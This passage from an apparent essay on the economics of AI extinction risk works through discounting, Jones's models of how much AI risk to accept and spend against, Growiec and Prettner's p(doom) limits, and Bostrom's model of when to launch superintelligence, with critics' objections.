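value = sum over each year t of (70 million × chance of surviving to year t) ÷ 1.005^t

The chance of surviving to year t is 0.998^t without the programme and 0.999^t with it. The table gives the results in millions of life-years.

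| Method | Without programme | With programme | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard fixed, discounted at 1.5% | 3,614 | 3,614 | 0 | −50 |
| Survival modelled, discounted at 1.5% | 3,350 | 3,478 | 128 | +78 |
| Survival modelled, discounted at 0.5% | 5,019 | 5,251 | 232 | +182 |

The middle row shows a mistake that even careful officials could make. They model the chance of survival correctly but then apply the old health rate, two-thirds of which is L. To the extent that L reflects extinction risk, this counts the same risk twice. In this example, the error removes almost half of the programme's benefit.

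Officials could reply that they would capture the main benefit of pandemic defences by counting the deaths prevented, as they do for road safety. That would cover much of what matters on a person-affecting view, but not the later lives that make up most of the value on the Total View. If the hazard returns to 0.2 per cent after the first century and officials also count all later years, the gain rises from 232 million to about 755 million life-years. With δ at zero, the gain is about 3.3 billion life-years, or almost half a century of life for the whole population. This matches Thorstad's result that halving one century's risk is worth half a century when later risk stays constant.

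Lowering the hazard also makes other long-term projects more valuable. The pandemic programme raises the chance that people will be around to use a railway in 100 years from 82 to 90 per cent. This makes the railway's expected benefits in that year about a tenth higher, an increase that a fixed discount rate also does not reflect.

The same flaw can make dangerous projects look safe. If a government relied on L to account for extinction risk when it appraised the life-extending technology from the earlier example, it would count the extra years of life but ignore the added risk, because L would be 1 per cent whether or not it approved the technology.

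Freeman and Groom's lower rate for social insurance does not solve this problem. It makes sense for disasters that people survive, because protection is worth more to people whom a pandemic has made poor. Extinction leaves no impoverished survivors, so the benefit of preventing it comes instead in all the ordinary years that follow. If officials hold the hazard fixed, the programme's gain is zero at any discount rate.

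Freeman and Groom's advice on transformational projects is more useful. They point out that such projects may change the economy's growth rate, which is one reason a standard discount rate may not suit them. A standard rate may not suit a project that changes the risk of catastrophe either. However, they reserve explicit welfare analysis for very large or very long projects, and this problem does not depend on a project's size. A cheap rule on laboratory safety could get most of its value from slightly reducing the risk of extinction, and a standard appraisal would miss that value.

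Modelling survival requires an estimate of how much a policy changes the hazard, and nobody can measure a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent a year. But officials can decide without a precise figure. With δ at 0.5 per cent, the pandemic programme is worth its cost if it removes at least 11 per cent of the hazard for a century, counting only people who live in that century. If officials also count everyone who lives later, it needs to remove only about 3.5 per cent.

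## Jones's estimates: how much AI risk to accept and how much to spend against it

The Green Book's discount rate held the chance of extinction fixed, so analysts could not use it to value a policy that changes that chance. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, lets the chance depend on policy in two models of artificial intelligence. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), he asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth and longer lives. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that advanced AI is coming anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

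### Growth against survival

Suppose AI raises the growth of consumption per person to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. A planner can stop at any point and keep the gains so far. Let g be the growth rate, h the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. One more year of AI raises consumption by g in every later year, but brings a chance h of losing those years altogether. She should therefore continue until:

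v = g/h

Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they affect both sides equally. Jones sets v at 6 for an average American, based on a value of about $250,000 for a year of life and yearly consumption of about $40,000. With g/h at 10, the planner continues until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, which is the μ of the Ramsey rule. If curvature is 1 (log utility), v is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold, after 40 years and a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If curvature is 2, v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher, after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4 per cent. If curvature is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and a total risk of 2 per cent. If AI carried a yearly risk of 2 per cent instead of 1,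 g/h would be 5, which is below today's v of 6, and the planner would not use AI at all.

Curvature matters so much because it can limit how good life can get. With a curvature of 2, Jones's formula for the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and death counts as zero. A year of life today is worth 6, and no amount of wealth can raise that above 7, whereas log utility has no upper limit.

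In Jones's second version, the extinction risk occurs only once, when people introduce AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk the planner should accept.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
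| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10 per cent growth.

### Which curvature?

Jones prefers values above 1 for the coefficient of relative risk aversion, as many economists do. With log utility, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, and he finds that unappealing. Because he objects to how much risk log utility would justify, his preference for higher values can't independently support accepting less risk.

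Some evidence suggests that the curvature is lower than 2. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites studies in which a 1 per cent rise in income raises what people will pay for safety by 0.5 to 1 per cent. He calculates that this implies a curvature of only 0.3 to 0.8. With a curvature of 2, doubling someone's consumption would more than quadruple the value of a year of her life, from 6 to 26 times today's consumption. The studies are good evidence against such a steep rise at ordinary incomes, but they can't show whether utility levels off at incomes nobody has yet had.

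A planner who is unsure about curvature faces the same problem as one who is unsure about the Total View. Suppose she has equal credence in curvatures of 1 (log utility) and 2, and treats an extra dollar today as equally valuable under both. For 10 per cent growth, she should accept a risk of up to about 24 per cent, which is much closer to the limit for log utility than to the limit for a curvature of 2. If AI would bring infinite consumption, the unlimited stakes would again lead to fanaticism, this time in favour of the gamble, because any nonzero credence in log utility would make her accept any risk below certainty.

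### Why longer lives change the answer

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones notes that, from one person's point of view, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss, so a lower risk of one can make up for a higher risk of the other. At a curvature of 2, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26 per cent even if AI did nothing for growth.

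Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces deaths. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, cutting Jones's discount rate by 1.45 percentage points lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In his simpler example without discounting, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction in exchange.

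That result requires room for the extra people. If Earth can support only a fixed number, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total years of life stay the same. The Total View then gives little reason to risk extinction for longer lives. People now alive would still gain, so a person-affecting view could favour a large gamble. Bostrom's later work on when to launch superintelligence starts from this possibility.

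### How little risk would a planner tolerate?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals conflict with human flourishing (misalignment), everyone dies at once. Otherwise, growth rises from 1.75 per cent a year to between 5 and 40 per cent. The table gives the highest probability of misalignment that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for 30 per cent growth.

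| Curvature | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

With log utility, a more patient planner tolerates more risk, because the benefits of faster growth keep accumulating. If utility has a ceiling, a very patient planner tolerates less, because most of the benefit comes early, before ordinary growth would have made people nearly as well off anyway.

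Growiec and Prettner also ask how late extinction would have to come for fast growth to be worth it, if extinction were certain. With a curvature of 1.5 and 30 per cent growth, it would have to be at least 118 years away at a discount rate of 5 per cent, 196 years at 3 per cent and about 3,570 years at 0.2 per cent. Without discounting, fast growth would not be worth it however late extinction came.

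The tiny probabilities in the last two rows of the table depend on an extreme value of life, so they support caution less strongly than they appear to. Growiec and Prettner give death the same utility as life at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. The next table keeps the 30 per cent growth and the 3 per cent discount rate but also shows the result if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption.

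| Curvature | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

Curvature still matters a great deal, but a planner who values life roughly as governments do would tolerate far more risk than Growiec and Prettner report.

### What is a 1 per cent risk worth?

Jones's second model starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum a population is willing to pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, that value is $10 million. US agencies use roughly this figure when they write safety rules. For a 1 per cent risk from AI, Jones calculates:

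$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. But the $10 million covers some 40 years of remaining life, and people could spread the payment over the years before the danger arrives. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, they would pay roughly 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year.

Multiplying like this works only for small risks. With the utility formula 7 − 1/c, a person would permanently give up 5.7 per cent of her consumption to avoid a 1 per cent risk of immediate death, close to the 6 per cent that multiplication gives. For a 10 per cent risk, she would give up 37.5 per cent, while multiplication gives 60. For a 50 per cent risk, she would give up 75 per cent, while multiplication gives an impossible 300.

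Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people limited their activity during the pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If it was worth giving up 4 per cent of GDP to reduce a 0.3 per cent risk, it should be worth giving up at least as much to reduce a larger one.

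Jones grants that nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount. The comparison is also weak because the 1.3 million Americans who died of Covid died despite the precautions. The mortality rate therefore does not show how much the precautions reduced the risk, or how much output was lost per life saved.

### Jones's spending model

The short calculation gives the value of removing the whole risk, but money might remove only some of it. In Jones's full model, people spend a fixed share of GDP every year until the danger arrives, and the risk that remains is:

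remaining risk = r × (1 − φ) + r × φ × (1 − ξ)^k

Here r is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of this removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. The exponent k is total spending measured in years of GDP, so spending 10 per cent of GDP a year for ten years makes k equal to 1.

In Jones's baseline, r is 1 per cent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives in ten years. Curvature is 2, a statistical life is worth $10 million, the discount rate is 1 per cent a year, and future generations are given no weight. Spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how the results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

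| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Value of a statistical life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some future people count | 29.5% |

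For the last row, Jones adds a future population as large as the present one and values each life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

He then runs 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain figures at random. For example, the initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 per cent, and the share of it that spending can remove ranges from none to all. With no weight on future people, the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. The best level is at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in a third of them, usually because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Adding the future population raises the average to 18.4 per cent. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested spending at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

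### Counting ten years of costs

These results are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers each person's risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000. Jones's recommended programme, which takes 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years, costs about $134,000 per person for a reduction worth about $33,000.

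The discrepancy seems to come from the units. People make the sacrifice in each of the ten years, but Jones's equation compares the value of their lives, measured in years of consumption, with a single year's sacrifice. The table gives the best share of GDP to spend when all ten years of costs are counted and his other assumptions stay the same. The rows for a 5 per cent risk and for 10,000 generations are additions to his cases.

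| Case | Jones's equation | With ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% risk | about 33% | about 8% |
| 1% risk, one future population counts | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 1% risk, 10,000 future generations count | about 93% | about 83% |

At an initial risk of 1 per cent, optimal spending would fall to zero in every case in Jones's table that counts only living people, and in most of his simulations. In the baseline, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 per cent. Many AI researchers think it is, and at the survey's lower median of 5 per cent the model still supports spending about 8 per cent of GDP. But on Jones's assumptions, a 1 per cent risk does not justify large spending unless future people count or spending reduces the risk more effectively than he supposes.

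### What would the money buy?

Nobody has measured how much each dollar spent on safety reduces the risk, and Jones's figures for φ and ξ are guesses. A government most needs to estimate what the first few projects would achieve, since it could stop after those. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of GDP, straightforward to justify. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, each percentage point of extinction risk removed is worth $34 trillion. Spending $100 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 34,000.

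In Jones's baseline, the first $100 billion of spending lowers AI risk by only about 0.001 percentage points. He assumes that early spending is hardly more effective than later spending. The $100 billion would pass the test if the best research projects were three times as effective as he assumes, which seems quite possible for a field with little funding so far. But some projects could make things worse. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that people trying to reduce AI risk often accuse one another of increasing it.

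Lashkari adds that it is unclear what kind of investment Jones has in mind. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI. The cost would then include lost growth and perhaps delayed cures. The spending model omits these costs, which are part of the trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

### Can the value of one life be multiplied by everyone?

Jones values extinction by adding up individual deaths, which treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider the first worse and accept less risk. People who pay for safer cars expect the rest of the world to carry on if they die, so the value they place on their own safety leaves out everything that extinction destroys besides the people now alive. For anyone who also cares about later generations or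 humanity's projects, Jones's sum is therefore a minimum estimate of the loss.

The economist Judith Chevalier suspects that the public may not value preventing extinction even that highly. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she uses American spending on asteroid defence as a test. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending lowered the risk of an asteroid killing the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That prevents about 4,000 expected deaths at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Yet in a 2023 survey, 60 per cent of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA.

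This is weak evidence that people think extinction matters less than the deaths it involves. Chevalier attributes about 40 per cent of the risk to smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, so the government was also spending little to prevent ordinary mass death. She suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, because an asteroid defence or a safer AI protects everyone. This problem could be worse for AI, since a country that restricts its own developers may lose business to one that doesn't.

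Using a single American value of life also hides disagreement about how much AI risk to accept. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times what she consumes in a year. She would accept AI with 10 per cent growth and a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, while the average American would refuse it. Most people in the world are much poorer than the average American, so a planner who represented everyone might accept more risk than one who represented only the United States.

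### Spending without counting future people

Like Jones, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against catastrophes without giving weight to future generations. They are right about cheap and effective measures, so a government can pay for these without first settling the dispute between the Total View and person-affecting views. If $100 billion removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, the benefit to Americans now alive is worth more than three times the cost. Pure time preference hardly affects this result either, because most of the lives at stake have already begun.

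The two views differ on measures that cost more or achieve less. With a 1 per cent risk and ten years of costs, Jones's baseline supports no spending if only people now alive count, but about 83 per cent of GDP if 10,000 future generations count. Even when both views support cheap safety research, they can differ on whether to build the technology at all. People now alive may have much to gain from an AI that could halve their death rate, so a person-affecting view can support both spending heavily on safety and accepting a large remaining risk.

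## Bostrom's timing model: when to launch superintelligence for people now alive

Bostrom pointed out in *Astronomical Waste* that people now alive have a reason to want advanced technology soon. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies this point to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. He looks for the launch date that would be best for people who already exist, leaving out later generations and matters he calls arcane, such as the moral status of digital minds.

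### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery, while some opponents compare it to playing Russian roulette with everyone's life. In his comparison, a patient with severe heart disease will probably die within months without an operation. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she will gain many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

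His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the probability of failure, x, satisfies:

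(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

For the general form, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant death rate m can expect 1/m more years. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, so launching is better if:

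x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The table gives this cutoff for Bostrom's main case and for one in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives.

| Quality of life after launch | 1,400 years remaining | 60 years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

### How long to wait

A patient might also postpone surgery until the surgeons improve. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of failure starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it by a constant fraction g every year. After t years the risk is p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). For a person alive today, a launch at time t gives an expected remaining life of:

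E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first part is the number of years she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the number of years she would then have.

The best date follows from comparing the gains and losses from a little more delay. Per year of waiting, safety research adds r × p/m₁ expected years, and she also gets the year itself. But she has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which costs her (1 − p)/m₁ expected years. At the best date these balance:

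r × p/m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk is already at or below this level, the best date is now. Otherwise the best wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year. The best policy is to wait 9.4 years, until the risk is 18.6 per cent. By then about 21 per cent of the people now alive would have died. Even so, the delay raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

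The next table gives the best wait in years for other cases from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. For an initial risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the table corrects the paper's printed figure of 14.3 years to 31.4, the result its formula gives.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
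| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| 10% | Now | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Both very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves unless the risk is above 69 per cent. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, people should wait until the risk is about 1 per cent, which takes under two years from an initial risk of 50 per cent. From the same initial risk, the wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 7.5 per cent a year.

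In the top row, where safety never improves, a launch with a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone still gives people 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 expected years, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. At 99 per cent they would get only 14, so they should never launch.

The constant death rate overstates the harm of waiting. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of them die every year, starting now. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of 8 billion people. Most people are young enough that they will very likely survive the next decade. If the death rate stayed at 0.8 per cent, the best wait in the example would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. The rate will rise as people now alive grow older, so the best wait is somewhere between the two.

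### Discounting one's own future

In Bostrom's model, pure time preference gives less weight to the later years of people already alive. If only length of life matters, a discount rate of δ lowers the risk at which to launch to:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + δ + r)

Discounting future years of life at 3 per cent a year lengthens the wait in the main example from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because it reduces the benefit of living for centuries much more than the loss from dying soon. With discounting, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of life today and 40 expected years are worth 18. The cutoff for launching now instead of never therefore falls from 97 to 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure, the best known in the paper, depends on people caring about their lives a thousand years from now almost as much as about next year.

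Some of the resulting delays amount to never launching. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best launch date at a 3 per cent discount rate is 142 years away. In the model, fewer than 3 per cent of the people now alive would still be living by then.

Discounting instead favours an earlier launch if life after the launch is much better, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. The next table shows the best wait when the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

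| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

The effect reverses when:

q₁/q₀ > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

With 10 per cent progress a year, life after the launch has to be only 23 per cent better than life now, but with 1 per cent progress it has to be about 3.4 times as good. Further improvements in quality matter less and less. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people with a 3 per cent discount rate should still wait 3.6 years in this example, because rushing would lower their chance of ever enjoying it.

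### Risk aversion and priority to the worse off

Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan or immediate death. Bostrom allows for this with a utility function in which each extra year adds less than the one before:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

Here x is a person's total life-years, adjusted for quality and discounted, and γ measures her aversion to risk. Bostrom mainly uses γ = 0.26, which comes from studies of how people value different lengths of life. Doubling a lifespan then multiplies its utility by only 1.67, so she would refuse the coin toss and want at least a 60 per cent chance of winning. If life after the launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3 per cent, this aversion to risk raises the best wait in the main example from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

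This effect is much smaller than that of curvature in Jones's model, where utility could approach a ceiling. With a γ of 0.26, utility has no ceiling, and the cutoff for launching now instead of never is still about 93 per cent without discounting. Bostrom also tries a function that levels off and gets broadly similar dates. But the studies concerned ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value a thousandth year of life.

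The best date also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula tells someone who expects to live 10 more years to wait about four months and accept a 48 per cent risk of death. Someone who expects to live 60 more years should wait nearly 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 13 per cent. Because poor and unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain, Bostrom argues that prioritarians should favour an earlier launch than utilitarians would. He thinks people in poor countries can expect to die sooner on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

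This depends on who counts as worse off. Someone who thinks a person has had a full life by about 70 would give more weight to the young, who still have a lot to lose from an early launch. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks old age looks unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives for more time.

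### Arriving quickly and pausing before launch

So far the model assumes that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom then separates the time before anyone can build the system from the time between building it and deploying it widely. Once researchers had the system, they could learn much more by testing it and could use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

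In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year at first, then at 25, then at 5 or 10, and finally at 2. Putting these rates into the basic formula, without discounting or risk aversion, shows why the best pause is usually short.

| Yearly fall in risk | Keep waiting if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 2% | 54% |

Suppose the risk falls at the 70 per cent annual rate for six months, then at the 25 per cent rate for a year. A risk that starts at 20 per cent would then fall to about 8 per cent. Once progress slows to 5 per cent a year, further waiting isn't worth it for people now alive, so the best time to launch for them is after 18 months. If the risk started at 50 per cent, the best time would be the same, with a risk of about 21 per cent at launch.

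Speeding up development before the system exists can also make sense, because a year of safety work is worth more once it does. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends heavily on the expected burst of safety progress after the system is built. If researchers could not learn much more from the finished system, or if its developers deployed it as soon as it worked, hurrying would bring the danger closer for little gain in safety.

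Bostrom also considers tests whose chance of failure equals the system's risk of causing a catastrophe. They work well for separating very dangerous systems from fairly safe ones. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5 or 95 per cent, one pass raises the probability of the lower risk from 50 to 95 per cent. But if the possible risks are 10 and 20 per cent, a pass raises it only from 50 to 53 per cent. With tests, the best launch date depends on the results instead of being fixed in advance. It is earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

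Medical progress without superintelligence would justify a longer wait. If people could expect 80 more years of life instead of 40, the best wait in the main example would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. Bostrom includes cases in which death rates fall sharply before the launch, but critics object that he never estimates how likely this is. The criticism is fair because much of the case for hurrying depends on having no other way to save people now alive.

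The model also assumes that a single decision-maker can set the launch date. Bostrom warns that real pauses could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent. Computing power might also keep growing during a pause and make later progress more abrupt. A leading developer that used its head start for safety work would avoid many of these problems, but its pause would end when a competitor caught up. For these reasons he denies that his model supports any particular policy.

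### The 97 per cent figure

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk of failure can also be read as the expected share of people the launch would kill. One critic used this reading to propose a deal in which 97 per cent of people die for certain and the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. The simple model values this deal the same as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the deal monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it to Bostrom's gamble, because the survivors could have children.

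Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. His later models add risk aversion and other considerations. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

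The reply addresses the number but not the comparison behind it. Under the model, people in the main example should launch at a risk of 18.6 per cent, and doing so is no worse than killing 18.6 per cent of people so that the rest can live for centuries. It is also doubtful that launching a system with a known chance of killing everyone merely allows progress. Inequality does make the critic's deal worse in one respect, but this hardly seems to outweigh the end of humanity.

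The model gives life after a failed launch a value of zero, but such a life might be worse than death. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary on the paper, lists this among the model's main weaknesses and gives the example of a permanent takeover by one's political enemies. When the risk of extinction is 95 per cent and safety never improves, launching gives 70 expected years, compared with 40 without a launch. But if 3 of those 95 percentage points instead led to 1,400 years as bad as ordinary life is good, launching would be worth only 70 − 42 = 28. Even a small chance of lasting misery can therefore reverse the model's most extreme results, although it would matter much less at low levels of risk.

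### People who want humanity to continue

The same commentary points out that many existing people care about the survival of the human species, apart from how long and how well they and their families live. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, also thinks that Bostrom's focus on well-being misses what most people want. He expects that most would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think it absurd to be asked.

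Bostrom's paper considers people's concern for others. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so he thinks the effects roughly cancel out. That argument does not cover the wish for humanity to continue, which counts only in favour of safety. Bostrom accepts that people have this wish but thinks it belongs in a separate analysis. He adds that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

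He is probably right about voters, but even modest concern for the future makes a large difference in his model. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the main example, they could then wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6 to 6.3 per cent. They would still expect to live for about 820 years. A person-affecting view can count what existing people want as well as how long they live, so this objection does not require the Total View.

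On the Total View, the best wait is longer still. Individual deaths before the launch matter much less if other people are born, and the main cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that hazard is h per year and a successful launch would end it, a total utilitarian who expects a very long future should launch when the risk falls to about:

p = h/(h + r)

If h is 0.1 per cent a year and the risk of failure starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, she should wait about 38 years, until the risk is below 1 per cent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs similar dangers against each other and concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks.

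### One part of a wider ethics

Bostrom does not claim that his person-affecting assumptions are correct. In reply to critics, he said that the view might be one component of a more plausible ethics, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament. He added that it is worth working out what each component implies, as his earlier papers did for a view that counts future people. According to a note on the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, other important factors would affect the best date overall. He had planned to include an analysis focused on existential risk, but says it might never get done.

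Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing the case for speed first, when policymakers may act on it before Bostrom completes the other analysis. Critics also object that the paper often drops its qualifications, for instance when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people do not count.

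It is reasonable to work out the best launch date under one moral view at a time, but the result is not even a rough guide to the best date overall when another credible view implies a wait four times as long. How much the person-affecting view should shorten the wait depends on the rule for combining moral theories. Under expected choiceworthiness, the person-affecting view might hardly matter, because the Total View can outweigh it, while bargaining could give it considerable influence.

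Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a heart patient chooses her own operation, whereas a launch would impose one on billions of people, including healthy children who could safely wait for a better surgeon. A majority vote would not fully solve this problem, because those who voted against the launch would face the same risk as everyone else.

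## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI, tested by each rule

Bostrom's timing model assumes that a single decision-maker chooses when to launch superintelligence. In 2026 the companies building frontier AI (the most capable systems) began to argue publicly about how fast to develop it. Any real slowdown would need several of them to agree, and probably the American and Chinese governments too.

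### What the developers proposed

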